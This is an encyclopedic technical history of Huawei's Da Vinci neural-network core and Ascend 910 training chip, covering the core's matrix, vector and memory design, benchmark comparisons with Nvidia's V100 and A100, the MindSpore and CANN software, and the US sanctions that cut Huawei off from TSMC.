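# Huawei's Da Vinci architecture and the Ascend 910 training chip

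## The Da Vinci core and how it multiplies matrices (2018–2019)

The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei introduced Da Vinci, a processor core for neural networks, in 2018. Its main component is a circuit that multiplies two 16×16 matrices in one clock cycle. Huawei designed versions of the core for phones, cars and data centres. In August 2019 it launched the Ascend 910, a chip with 32 of the cores for training neural networks. US export controls then cut Huawei off from the chip's manufacturer, and redesigned successors to the chip became the base of China's domestic hardware for AI training.

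Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, then applies a simple function to the result. Computers process many examples at once, so the input is also a table, and most of the work in a layer is multiplying these two tables, or matrices. In training, the computer passes examples forward through the layers, measures the error of the output, and works backward to find how each weight should change. The backward pass also consists mostly of matrix multiplication. Inference, the use of a trained network on new data, needs only the forward pass.

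Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, so the basic step is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chip makers count a MAC as two operations and state speeds in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or TOPS (trillions of operations of any kind per second). These are usually peak figures, which assume that every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle. Training commonly uses 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16), while inference can often use 8-bit integers (INT8), which take up half the memory.

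A general-purpose processor (CPU) can do this work, but it devotes much of its circuitry to branches, interruptions and mixed types of data, according to Huawei's course slides, *Atlas AI Computing Platform*. A graphics processor (GPU) applies thousands of small cores to large amounts of uniform data. A neural processing unit (NPU) is more specialised still, and Da Vinci is the core of Huawei's NPUs. Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, designed it, according to the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights. HiSilicon sends its designs to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures chips for other companies.

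Huawei wanted one design for everything from wearables to data centres. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), the slides for a talk at the Hot Chips conference, puts the range of computing power across these applications at about a factor of a million. *Ascend* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2021) says that an optimal architecture exists in theory for every application, but that the cost of designing chips and developing software tools forces a compromise between efficiency and generality. According to the live notes in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (Cutress, 2019), the speaker at Hot Chips said that the devices need to conform to one architecture because a software stack takes a great deal of effort.

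Huawei announced the Ascend series in Shanghai on 10 October 2018. Huawei (2018) presented it as the first in the world to serve "all scenarios", meaning public and private clouds, edge computing (processing close to where data arise), industrial devices and consumer devices. The company argued that the unified architecture would make it easy to move AI applications between these settings. It also introduced CANN, a software layer with a library of operators, and MindSpore, a framework for writing and training networks. The first two chips were the Ascend 910 and the smaller Ascend 310. In *Huawei unveils two advanced AI chips as part of its ‘big bet’*, Li (2018) quoted Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as claiming that the 910 had the "greatest computing density in a single chip".

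### Scalar, vector and cube units

The core contains three units, each for a different kind of arithmetic. Liao and colleagues label them 1D, 2D and 3D, after a table in which the amount of computation grows as N, N² and N³, or 16, 256 and 4,096 for N = 16.

The scalar unit works on single numbers. Like a very small CPU, it runs loops, takes branches, calculates memory addresses and sends instructions to the other units. It is slow compared with a normal CPU, and Huawei's current programmer documentation, *Basic Architecture*, advises keeping if/else statements and similar calculations to a minimum.

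The vector unit is 2,048 bits wide, so it applies one operation to 128 FP16 numbers at a time. Its tasks include activation functions (the simple functions at the end of a layer), normalisation, and special operations for image recognition, such as sorting candidate objects.

The cube unit contains 4,096 (16 × 16 × 16) MAC circuits for FP16. For INT8 it performs 8,192 MACs per cycle, enough to multiply a 16×32 matrix by a 32×16 one. The advantage of this arrangement is that it reuses each input number. Two N×N matrices contain 2N² numbers, but their product takes N³ MACs, so each number is used in N multiplications. A larger cube would reuse each number more but waste more circuits on small matrices. Programs for the cube work with blocks whose sides are multiples of 16, so when one of the matrices has a single column, the rest of its block is padding and only a sixteenth of the multiplications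 are useful. Such shapes are common enough that *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) deals only with them.

In the Ascend 910's floor plan, the cube in each core measures 1.6 by 1.2 millimetres. It delivers 8 TFLOPS, or about 4.2 TFLOPS per square millimetre. The vector unit measures 0.9 by 1 millimetre and delivers 0.128 TFLOPS, a rate consistent with 32-bit arithmetic. Even if the vector unit ran at twice that rate, which its width would allow for FP16, the cube would deliver about 15 times as many TFLOPS per square millimetre.

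### Buffers and the movement of data

The core's arithmetic units need a constant supply of numbers, which the core keeps in several small memories. Liao and colleagues give their sizes. Two 64 KB buffers, L0A and L0B, hold the left and right matrices for the cube, and a 256 KB buffer, L0C, collects the results. L1, a 1 MB store behind these buffers, holds data that the cube will need repeatedly. The vector and scalar units have their own 256 KB memory, the unified buffer.

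A 16×16 tile of FP16 numbers takes 512 bytes, so L0A has room for 128 tiles. L0C keeps its running totals in FP32, the 32-bit format, because a long sum would quickly exceed what FP16 can represent. FP16 keeps only 11 significant binary digits and cannot hold a value as large as 65,536.

The memory transfer engine (MTE) moves data between these buffers. On the way, it can transpose matrices, decompress weights and perform img2col, a conversion that lays out overlapping patches of an image as a matrix. The cube can then compute a convolution, the usual operation in image recognition, as an ordinary matrix product.

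A block of data travels from main memory to L1, then to L0A or L0B, through the cube into L0C, and back to main memory through the vector unit and the unified buffer. In the original core, according to *NeutronSparse* (2026), the cube feeds the vector unit directly and one scalar unit controls both. Huawei separated the cube and the vector unit in later generations. Huawei's current *Storage Units* documentation describes three engines along this route. MTE2 brings data in from main memory, MTE1 carries it from L1 to the L0 buffers, and MTE3 writes results from the unified buffer back to main memory.

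Most processors have caches, which automatically keep copies of recently used data nearby. The Da Vinci core has no cache for the cube's operands. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SGEMM-cube*, a study of the 2019 chip at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, stress that software must issue every transfer explicitly and that the hardware does not compensate for a poor choice of block size. They regard this as the main reason GPU programs do not carry over efficiently.

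### A worked example

The cube can multiply one pair of 16×16 FP16 matrices per cycle. The result has 256 entries, each the sum of 16 products, so the multiplication takes 4,096 MACs. The two input matrices together contain 512 numbers, or 1,024 bytes. If every MAC circuit fetched its own pair of numbers, the cube would need 4,096 × 4 = 16,384 bytes per cycle, sixteen times as much.

Real matrices are larger, and the program has to cut them into tiles. A 256×256 matrix consists of 16 × 16 = 256 tiles. For each tile of the result, the cube multiplies 16 pairs of tiles in succession and adds up the products in L0C:

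C<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>i1</sub>B<sub>1j</sub> + A<sub>i2</sub>B<sub>2j</sub> + … + A<sub>i16</sub>B<sub>16j</sub>

The whole product therefore takes 256 × 16 = 4,096 steps. At a clock speed of 1 GHz, or a billion cycles per second, they take about 4.1 microseconds. The Ascend 910 runs at roughly this clock speed, since 8 TFLOPS per core divided by 8,192 operations per cycle gives 0.98 GHz.

Each input matrix occupies 128 KB, so both fit into L1 with space left over. But each is twice the size of its L0 buffer, so it has to pass through in pieces. The result has 65,536 four-byte entries, which fill L0C exactly.

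The 4.1-microsecond figure applies only if the input data is already loaded. The Ascend 910 gets its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package, which supply 1.2 terabytes per second. Split equally, that gives each core 37.5 gigabytes per second. At that rate the two input matrices would take 7 microseconds to arrive, leaving the cube idle for much of the time.

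Xue and colleagues calculate the same constraint for the whole chip by dividing 256 TFLOPS by 1.2 TB/s. A program must perform about 213 operations on every byte it fetches from HBM, but the example performs only 128. By the same calculation, Nvidia's A100 needs about 153 operations per byte and the later H100 about 295, so the Ascend 910's requirement is demanding but not exceptional. Larger matrices can meet it in principle, because arithmetic grows with the cube of their size and data only with the square. The program must then choose its blocks so that it reuses each number as much as possible while that number is in the core.

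### Separate queues and explicit synchronisation

Data transfers add no running time if they happen while the cube is working. Programmers write sequential code for the core. The scalar unit executes the scalar instructions and distributes the others among separate queues for the cube, the vector unit and the MTE. Instructions in one queue start in order, but different queues run in parallel, so the MTE can load the next block while the cube multiplies the current one.

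Because the queues run in parallel, the cube may start on a block before it has arrived, or the MTE may overwrite numbers that the cube still needs. *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (Wróblewski, Gottardo and Zouzias, 2025) states that the programmer is responsible for preventing this. A SetFlag instruction in the MTE queue sets a marker once a transfer is complete, and a matching WaitFlag in the cube queue holds back all later cube instructions until the marker is set. Within a single queue, PipeBarrier makes an instruction wait until the previous one has finished reading and writing. A missing flag can produce wrong results, while too many flags make the units wait for each other and undo the benefit of having several queues.

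*Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) points out that GPUs do more of this work in hardware. Liao and colleagues considered hardware threads, which would let the chip switch to another task whenever one had to wait. They noted that threads need extra circuitry and would all have to share the one cube, so they turned to software instead. Experts could control the parallelism directly in CCE, a C-like language. One level up, a tool called TIK could turn the body of any loop into software threads. At the third level, TBE let novices describe an operation mathematically and leave the rest to the compiler. Huawei's current documentation recommends a programming model that inserts the synchronisation automatically, and warns that doing it by hand can complicate a program.

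Careful hand programming can keep the cube busy. The 2019 chip has no FP32 matrix unit, so Xue and colleagues approximated each FP32 matrix product with three FP16 products, which lowers the attainable peak from 256 to 85.3 TFLOPS. They kept blocks of the left matrix in L1 for as long as possible and streamed the right matrix through two alternating buffers, one filling while the other fed the cube. They reached 65.3 TFLOPS, or 77% of the lower peak. This result is for large, expertly tuned matrix products, which are about the most favourable case for the core. A complete network also contains many operations that make little use of the cube.

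### The memory gap

A table in the Hot Chips talk compared how much data each level of memory can deliver with how much the arithmetic units could consume if they never reused a number.

| Level | Bandwidth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units (512 TOPS) | 2,048 TB/s | 1 |
| L0 buffers | 2,048 TB/s | 1 |
| L1 buffer | 200 TB/s | 1/10 |
| L2, shared by all cores | 20 TB/s | 1/100 |
| HBM | 1 TB/s | 1/2,000 |
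| Links within a server | 50 GB/s | 1/40,000 |
| Links between servers | 10 GB/s | 1/200,000 |

On any fast AI chip, each step away from the arithmetic units cuts bandwidth by a large factor, so the program has to use each number more times before fetching the next. Finding the best order of operations is hard. Liao and colleagues write that there are millions of valid ways to map one computation onto the core, and they had the compiler search for the best one.

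The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. A demand of 2,048 TB/s corresponds to four bytes for each of 512 trillion operations per second. But a MAC counts as two operations, and the 512 TOPS figure is for INT8, where a pair of operands takes two bytes. With one new pair per MAC, the demand is 512 TB/s for both INT8 and FP16, and the gap is about 500 to 1. The L2 entry is also generous, since another slide in the same talk lists only 4 TB/s for the Ascend 910 at that level.

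The designers made the connection from L1 to L0A four times as wide as the one from L1 to L0B. In image recognition, the left matrix holds the image data, with a row for every position in the image, and the right matrix holds the weights, with a column for every output channel. There are usually far more positions than channels, so the core can keep a tile of weights in place while many tiles of image data pass through.

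### Balancing the cube against the vector unit

Like memory, the vector unit can hold up the cube. It is 32 times slower in operations per cycle, yet nearly every matrix product needs some vector work afterwards. In the 256×256 example, the vector unit processes 128 of the 65,536 results per cycle, so each operation it applies to all of them takes 512 cycles. The product takes the cube 4,096 cycles, so the vector unit can perform eight operations on every result while the cube computes the next block, and the total time hardly grows. If the inner dimension shrinks from 256 to 32, the cube finishes in 512 cycles and has to wait whenever the results need more than one vector operation.

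Liao and colleagues plotted the ratio of cube time to vector time for the language model BERT and the image-recognition networks MobileNet and ResNet-50. The ratio varied widely between layers and between networks; the chart's scale runs to 12 for MobileNet, a compact network for phones, and to 60 for ResNet-50. No fixed proportion of cube to vector circuits can suit every layer and network. The engineers chose one that, in most cases, lets the vector unit finish its work within the time the cube takes. They considered the cube the most valuable resource and thought it should never have to wait for the vector unit.

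### Core versions and the Ascend 310

Huawei kept the structure but changed the size of the units to suit everything from small devices to data centres. The Hot Chips slides list three versions.

| Version | Cube operations per cycle | Equivalent MACs | Vector operations per cycle | L2 bandwidth per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 8,192 | 4,096 | 256 | 94–250 GB/s, depending on the chip |
| Lite | 4,096 | 2,048 | 128 | 38.4 GB/s |
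| Tiny | 512 | 256 | 32 | none |

Cutress's notes list 8,192 and 512 as numbers of MACs, but in the slides they are numbers of operations, so the notes double the size of the cube. Huawei's Kirin 990 phone processor contains the Lite version, according to the company's *DaVinci*, a 2020 edition of the slides. The Tiny version has more vector capacity relative to its cube, with a ratio of 16 to 1 instead of 32 to 1.

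The Ascend 310 is a chip for inference in devices such as cameras and robots. Huawei also called it Ascend-Mini, although its two cores are the Max version. Together they perform 16,384 FP16 operations per cycle, so the stated 8 TFLOPS imply a clock speed of about 0.5 GHz, half that of the Ascend 910. INT8 doubles the operations per cycle and gives 16 TOPS. The chip draws at most 8 watts, against up to 350 for the Ascend 910. Huawei added eight small Arm processor cores, an 8 MB buffer and circuits that decode 16 video streams at once. The chip uses ordinary mobile memory instead of HBM, with a bandwidth of about 60 GB/s, so its programs, too, must perform over 130 operations per byte to keep the cubes busy.

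Huawei supported its choice of a large cube by comparing performance per unit of chip area. Liao and colleagues converted both designs to a 12-nanometre process and reported 1.7 TFLOPS in 5.2 mm² for a GPU core with a matrix unit, and 8 TFLOPS in 13.2 mm² for a Da Vinci core with its memory. This works out to 0.33 TFLOPS per square millimetre for the GPU core and 0.61 for the Da Vinci core, an advantage of about 85% for Da Vinci. The figures are Huawei's own and compare peak rates, and the slide does not identify the GPU.

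The comparison also seems to convert the area to 12 nanometres but not the clock speed. A Max core needs about 1 GHz to reach 8 TFLOPS, and the Ascend 910 runs at that speed on a more advanced 7-nanometre process. Each core in the Ascend 310, which Huawei built at 12 nanometres, delivers 4 TFLOPS. Over 13.2 mm², that is 0.30 TFLOPS per square millimetre, slightly less than the GPU. The Ascend 310 is a low-power chip, and Huawei may have been able to run the same core faster at 12 nanometres with a larger power budget, but it published no such result.

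## The Ascend 910 launch and its performance against Nvidia's chips (2019–2021)

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in Shenzhen on 23 August 2019, four days after the Hot Chips talk. In its launch statement, Huawei (2019) quoted Eric Xu as saying that the chip had "more computing power than any other AI processor in the world". The company put the chip's speed at 256 TFLOPS in FP16 and 512 TOPS in INT8, and its maximum power at 310 watts instead of the planned 350. *Huawei launches 'world's most powerful' AI chip Ascend 910* (Gong, 2019) reports that Huawei also promised lower prices than those of products with the V100, then Nvidia's main training chip. TechInsights dates the first shipments of Ascend 910 cards and servers to early 2020, and notes that a complete card still drew 350 watts.

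### Inside the package

The Ascend 910 consists of several pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package. The largest measures 31.25 by 14.6 millimetres, or 456 mm², and contains the 32 Da Vinci cores. TSMC made it on N7+, a 7-nanometre process that uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print some layers. A second die of 168 mm², called Nimbus, handles input and output. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Nimbus was made on an older 16-nanometre process. Four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold 32 GB and deliver about 1.2 TB/s. Two dummy dies keep the package mechanically uniform.

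A mesh network of six rows and four columns connects the cores to each other and to memory. Each core can read at 128 GB/s and write at the same rate, according to Liao and colleagues. Together, the 32 cores can read the chip's shared 32 MB buffer at 4 TB/s. Each core also has about 1.6 MB of its own buffers, or 52 MB across all the cores, which brings the chip's fast memory to 84 MB.

The compute die also contains 16 Arm-compatible CPU cores, which Huawei took from its Kunpeng 920 server processor. They can run a full operating system, so the chip can work without a separate host processor. Three direct links of 30 GB/s each let four chips form a fully connected group, and two 100-gigabit Ethernet ports connect the chip to other servers.

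The peak performance follows from the size of the cube units:

32 cores × 8,192 operations per cycle × 1 billion cycles per second ≈ 262 TFLOPS

Huawei's figure of 256 TFLOPS is 32 cores times a rounded 8 TFLOPS per core, and excludes the vector units. CSET found five models of the chip in technical documents, with 30 to 32 active cores. The fastest appears to reach 320 TFLOPS, which would require a clock speed of about 1.2 GHz with all 32 cores active. Two of the five were named "910 B" and "910 B Pro", but are largely unrelated to the redesigned 910B of 2022. The calculations below use the launch figure of 256 TFLOPS.

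### The "most powerful" claim and the density slide

On paper, the claim held against Nvidia and Google. Gong put Nvidia's V100 at 125 TFLOPS and 300 watts, so the Ascend 910, at 256 TFLOPS, had about twice the peak for 3% more power. Huawei credited Google's TPU v3 with 105 TFLOPS. The claim may not have held against the startup Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, which draws up to 20 kilowatts. Cerebras had released no performance figures, but *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2020) mentions discussion that the processor's peak exceeded 1,000 TFLOPS. Nvidia retook the lead from Huawei in 2020 with the A100, which has a peak of 312 TFLOPS.

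Huawei also claimed a large advantage in computing density, using an area for the Ascend 910 that covered only its 32 cores. A slide in the Hot Chips talk lists 120 TFLOPS in 416 mm² for the V100 and 256 TFLOPS in 182.4 mm² for the Ascend 910, or 0.29 and 1.40 TFLOPS per square millimetre, nearly a fivefold difference. The 32 cores measure 1.9 by 3 millimetres each and take up only 40% of the compute die. The 182.4 mm² excludes the network, the shared buffer, the CPU cores and the memory connections.

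The V100's area leaves out the same kinds of circuits. The V100 has 80 cores, which occupy 416 mm² of its 815 mm² die at the 5.2 mm² per GPU core that Huawei gave elsewhere in the talk. The slide therefore treats both chips alike, but whole-chip figures better reflect what a buyer gets. Counting the full V100 die and the Ascend 910's compute and input-output dies, the V100 delivers 0.15 TFLOPS per square millimetre and the Ascend 910 delivers 0.41, which reduces the Ascend's advantage to a factor of 2.8.

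Much of the fivefold difference on the slide comes from manufacturing. TSMC made the V100 on a 12-nanometre process, and by Huawei's conversion, a Da Vinci core would grow from 5.7 to 13.2 mm² at 12 nanometres. That factor of 2.3 accounts for roughly half of the difference in multiplicative terms. If the conversion is reliable, the rest reflects the design of the core.

### MindSpore and CANN

At the same event, Huawei launched MindSpore, a framework that lets researchers describe a neural network in a few lines of Python. The most widely used frameworks were Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch.

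A layer might multiply its input X by the weights W and then apply an activation function. MindSpore translates the Python code for this into a graph, in which each node is an operation and each connection carries an array of numbers. It then works out the backward pass by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to each operation in turn. For the product XW, this adds two matrix products, one to calculate how W should change and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Training a layer therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it.

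In the software stack that Liao and colleagues present, the graph next goes to a Graph Engine, which works independently of the type of chip. The layer below, CANN, handles the hardware. Its library contains programs that run individual operations on a Da Vinci core, and users can write their own for operations it lacks. A task scheduler then distributes the work among the cores of one server or a whole cluster. TensorFlow and PyTorch can replace MindSpore at the top of the stack.

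CANN does for Ascend chips what CUDA does for Nvidia's. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training large models with Ascend chips, matches the parts of the two systems, which each have a driver, a runtime, a library of ready-made operations and a language for writing new ones. According to the paper, frameworks built on CUDA cannot use Ascend chips directly, and simple adaptations are costly and slow.

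Huawei thus needed software that suited its chip, and people to use that software. According to Gong, Xu said at the launch that Huawei was making MindSpore open source mainly to attract developers to its platform and so win customers for its own hardware and cloud services. Ma (2019), in *Huawei launches own AI computing framework*, described MindSpore as an attempt at a better alternative to TensorFlow at a time of US restrictions. Huawei published the code on 31 March 2020. The company claimed that a typical language network took 20% less core code in MindSpore than in leading frameworks, and that developers became at least 50% more efficient, but it did not name the network or the frameworks.

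### Training speed on ResNet-50

Huawei's main evidence at the launch was ResNet-50, which chip makers commonly use for comparisons. The company stated that the Ascend 910 with MindSpore trained it about twice as fast as "other mainstream training cards using TensorFlow". In the Chinese version published by Huanqiu, the claim is "nearly" twice as fast. BestHub's *How Huawei Ascend 910 Redefines AI Training Performance*, a secondary source, gives figures of 1,802 images per second against 965.

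The comparison changes both the chip and the framework, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Huawei also did not name the competing card. If it was a V100, 965 images per second was a weak result, because Nvidia had already reported 1,350 on a single V100 with improved software. Huawei's advantage over that figure would have been about a third.

Huawei published more detailed results in 2020. MindSpore's *Benchmarks* page lists 1,787 images per second for one Ascend 910 on Huawei's cloud, in mixed precision (mostly FP16, with FP32 where accuracy requires it) and with batches of 32 images. The Chinese edition, *基准性能*, adds that the entire training process ran on the chip. A few versions later, *Benchmarks* listed 2,115 images per second. This 18% gain came with newer software but also batches of 256, which give the cube larger matrices to work on.

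TechInsights calculated that the Ascend 910's 1,787 images per second was only 9% faster than the V100. That implies about 1,640 for the V100, but the firm does not name its source. Nvidia's own figures for one V100 are lower and depend on the software framework: 1,270 to 1,300 images per second in TensorFlow and 1,376 to 1,492 in MXNet. Huawei's page refers readers to the TensorFlow results, which give its chip the largest lead, at least 37%. Against the best MXNet result, the lead is 20%.

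Calculating how much of its peak each chip used requires the number of operations per image. The forward pass of ResNet-50 takes about 4.1 billion MACs, or 8.2 billion operations, and training takes three times as many, about 24.6 billion. Published counts often give "4 billion operations" for the forward pass because they count each MAC as one operation. Using that figure would halve the results. *Characterizing Deep Learning Training Workloads on Alibaba-PAI* (2019) gives a similar figure for training, 1.56 trillion operations per step, which is 24.4 billion per image if the batch held 64 images.

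| Chip | Framework | Batch size | Images per second | TFLOPS achieved | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | MindSpore 0.2 | 32 | 1,787 | 44 | 17% |
| Ascend 910 | MindSpore 0.5 | 256 | 2,115 | 52 | 20% |
| V100 | TensorFlow | 256 | 1,300 | 32 | 26% |
| V100 | MXNet | 256 | 1,492 | 37 | 29% |
| A100 (40 GB) | TensorFlow | 256 | 2,375 | 58 | 19% |
| A100 (80 GB) | MXNet | 512 | 3,410 | 84 | 27% |

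The V100 reached a higher share of its peak performance than the Ascend 910 in every pairing, which made up for much of its lower peak. The A100's two results differ by over 40%, although both come from the same type of chip, one with more memory and software from two years later. A difference of 10 or 20% between manufacturers is therefore weak evidence of a difference in the hardware itself.

A much larger test reached a similar share of peak performance. In *AIPerf*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran an automated search for network designs, starting from ResNet-50, on 4,096 Ascend 910 chips at Peng Cheng Laboratory. Using a mathematical count of the operations, they measured 194.53 quadrillion per second, or about 47 TFLOPS per chip, which is 19% of the peak.

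### Memory bandwidth and the lack of FP32

The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth is part of the explanation. The Ascend 910 has twice the V100's peak throughput but only about a third more memory bandwidth (1.2 TB/s against 0.9 TB/s). To reach its peak, it must therefore perform about 213 operations per byte from HBM, compared with about 139 for the V100.

Many parts of ResNet-50 fall well short of this. One early layer turns 64 channels into 256 at each of 56 × 56 positions in an image. Each position takes 64 × 256 MACs, or 32,768 operations. The layer reads 64 numbers and writes 256 per position, which makes 640 bytes in FP16, so it performs 51 operations per byte. If its data pass through HBM, it can reach at most 24% of the Ascend 910's peak, or 37% of the V100's. With a batch of 32 images, the output alone takes 51 MB, more than the Ascend 910's shared buffer can hold. Normalisation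 and activation functions perform far fewer operations per byte than this layer.

If memory were the only limit, the Ascend 910 would train about 1.36 times as fast as the V100. Huawei's first result was 1.20 to 1.37 times Nvidia's best figures in the two frameworks, but its later result was 1.42 to 1.63 times those figures, so other factors must also have contributed, probably including batch size and software maturity.

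The original A100 had a similar problem. The 153 operations per byte that Xue and colleagues calculate for the A100 apply to the 80 GB version. Nvidia stated in 2021 that this version's memory was nearly 30% faster than the original's, so the original had about 1.55 TB/s and needed about 200 operations per byte. In TensorFlow, it reached almost the same share of its peak as the Ascend 910 did with MindSpore.

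The second limit is that the cube cannot multiply FP32 matrices, so training on the Ascend 910 depends on mixed precision. FP16 rounds values below about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to zero, and the numbers in the backward pass can be that small. Programs usually avoid this by multiplying the error by a large factor before the backward pass and dividing the results by it afterwards.

Users of Nvidia's chips could fall back on FP32 or, on the A100, TF32, a format that accepts FP32 data but multiplies it with less precision. In the TensorFlow tests, a V100 trained ResNet-50 at 412 to 432 images per second in FP32, and an A100 reached 909 in TF32. Both are much slower than mixed precision, but they let people run existing programs first and optimise them later. Six years after the Ascend 910's launch, the three-product method of Xue and colleagues offers a substitute for FP32 multiplication on that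 chip. It preserves 22 significant binary digits instead of 24 and works only within a limited range of magnitudes, and the researchers caution that it cannot replace FP32 multiplication in general. The chip is poorly suited to scientific simulations for the same reason, since they often need FP32 or higher precision.

### Clusters and other networks

Large training runs use many chips, which have to exchange their results after every step. In MindSpore's later figures, 16 Ascend 910 chips processed 32,768 images per second, or 97% of 16 times the speed of one chip. Nvidia's server with 16 V100s processed 21,484 per second in MXNet, or 90% of 16 times the speed of one V100. The Ascend 910's lead over the V100 grew from 42% with one chip to 53% with 16.

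Huawei reported training the language model BERT at 210 sentences per second on one chip, and later at 269. TechInsights described the first figure as about 25% faster than the V100 and attributed it to BERT-base, the smaller version of the model. Huawei's page lists the model as BERT-Large, with 24 layers and sentences of 128 tokens (words or parts of words). The arithmetic supports Huawei's label. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and BERT-Large has about 300 million weights in its layers, so 210 sentences per second correspond to about 48 TFLOPS. That is 19% of the chip's peak, close to the ResNet-50 results, while BERT-base would reach only about 5%. The 25% lead is uncertain because TechInsights may have compared different versions of the model.

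Recommendation systems, which look up entries in very large tables and do relatively little arithmetic, did worse. When Huawei divided one such model, Wide & Deep, among 32 chips, the chips together processed only 6.3 times as many samples per second as a single chip. According to the South China Morning Post's *Amid US restrictions, research points to new opportunities*, researchers at Renmin University in Beijing found in tests that Ascend chips used less power than GPUs and beat the V100 on certain models, but were unsuitable for sparse workloads, in which most of the numbers are zero.

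Images or sentences per second can mislead, because a change that speeds up each training step may also increase the number of steps the network needs. MLPerf, a benchmark that companies and universities developed together, instead measures the time a system takes to train a network to a set accuracy. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the first round, ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through the data with batches of about 4,000 images, but over 80 with batches of about 16,000, which raised computation by 30%. Big clusters need big batches, so a fair comparison requires clusters of similar size. MLPerf also prescribes one version of ResNet-50, because earlier speed claims were based on slightly different networks.

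Cutress noted that when someone at Hot Chips asked whether Huawei would take part in MLPerf, the answer was to "await an announcement". Huawei entered the 2020 round, v0.7, with 512 chips and submitted results only for ResNet-50. TechInsights found this cluster 32% faster than a similar one with V100s, and put its score at about 90% of that of 512 A100s. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf 0.7 Training Results When Winners Only Apply* compared it with eight V100s on Google's cloud and found about 56 times the speed for 64 times the chips. That would make each Ascend 910 slower than a V100, but the site pointed out that the difference in scale makes the comparison difficult. The result for clusters of equal size is better evidence.

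Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University entered the next round, v1.0, in June 2021 and added BERT. In *Latest MLPerf Results*, Russell (2021) described their system as having 64 Ascend 910 chips, but the institutions wrote in a statement reproduced in the article that each pod had 64 chips and that they ran tests on 2, 4 and 16 pods, or 128 to 1,024 chips. They again used MindSpore. In the same round, Nvidia claimed that the A100 had the best per-chip result of any commercially available system on all eight tests. It also reported that the A100 had become up to 2.1 times as fast since the previous round, largely through better software and communication between chips.

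TechInsights concluded that the Ascend 910 gave Huawei's customers "a viable alternative for AI acceleration", even though Nvidia had overtaken it. CSET judged that the chip matched the A100 on paper but fell short in practice. The ResNet-50 results are compatible with both views. A customer who trained image networks with MindSpore lost perhaps 10% in performance against the A100 in a large cluster, though the gap on a single chip could reach 38% once Nvidia's software had matured. The evidence for other uses is weaker, because TechInsights relied on a few results that Huawei had obtained with its own software, and CSET cites no benchmark. According to *AcOrch* (2026), later studies found that Ascend processors matched or beat contemporary GPUs on various networks and ran faster with MindSpore than with PyTorch. The many researchers who already worked in PyTorch therefore had to change frameworks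 to get the chip's full speed.

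## US sanctions, the loss of TSMC and the redesigned chip (2019–2025)

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, three months before the company launched the Ascend 910. Organisations on the list may receive US technology only under licence. TSMC could still make the chip until 2020, when the department extended its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. CSET dates both steps to 2020, but the listing came a year before the rule change.

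### The Entity List and the launch

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, with effect from 16 May 2019. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, cited an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions against Iran. Anyone supplying the listed companies with items subject to US export rules now needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse.

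The loss of design software was a serious problem for HiSilicon, which used programs from two US companies, Synopsys and Cadence. At the launch of the Ascend 910, Eric Xu said that neither could work with Huawei any longer (Barrett, 2019, *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive*). He expected the restrictions to last and to make work less efficient, but called this "not an insurmountable challenge" and said "there will always be alternative companies". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, however, wrote of a "live or die moment" in a memo to staff that week. The design of the Ascend 910 was complete by then, so the loss of the software mainly threatened its successors.

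TSMC could keep making the chip because the Entity List restrictions did not cover chips that a Taiwanese foundry made from Huawei's own designs. In a statement of 15 May 2020, *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the U.S. Department of Commerce objected that Huawei was still designing chips with US software and ordering them from foreign foundries that used US equipment.

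### The Foreign Direct Product Rule

The rule change that the department announced that day covered designs that Huawei or its listed affiliates produced with certain US software and technology, and chips that foreign factories made from those designs with certain US equipment. A foundry needed a licence if it knew that the chips were destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate. Chips already in production on 15 May were exempt if they shipped within 120 days.

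In its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) on 16 July, TSMC said that it had accepted no new orders or production starts from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship wafers to Huawei after 14 September. Caixin Global (2020) attributed the statement to TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu. When an analyst asked whether TSMC might build an advanced production line without American technology, management replied that this would be extremely difficult and that the company was not attempting it. TSMC still expected its revenue to grow by more than 20% that year because other customers were taking up much of the capacity. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, Huawei had been the only customer for N7+, the process TSMC used for the Ascend 910.

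The May rule applied only to chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy finished chips designed by other companies. On 17 August 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce extended the rule to foreign-made chips based on US technology whenever a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or when the chips would go into a Huawei product. The department also added 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, including Huawei's cloud companies in China, according to *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020).

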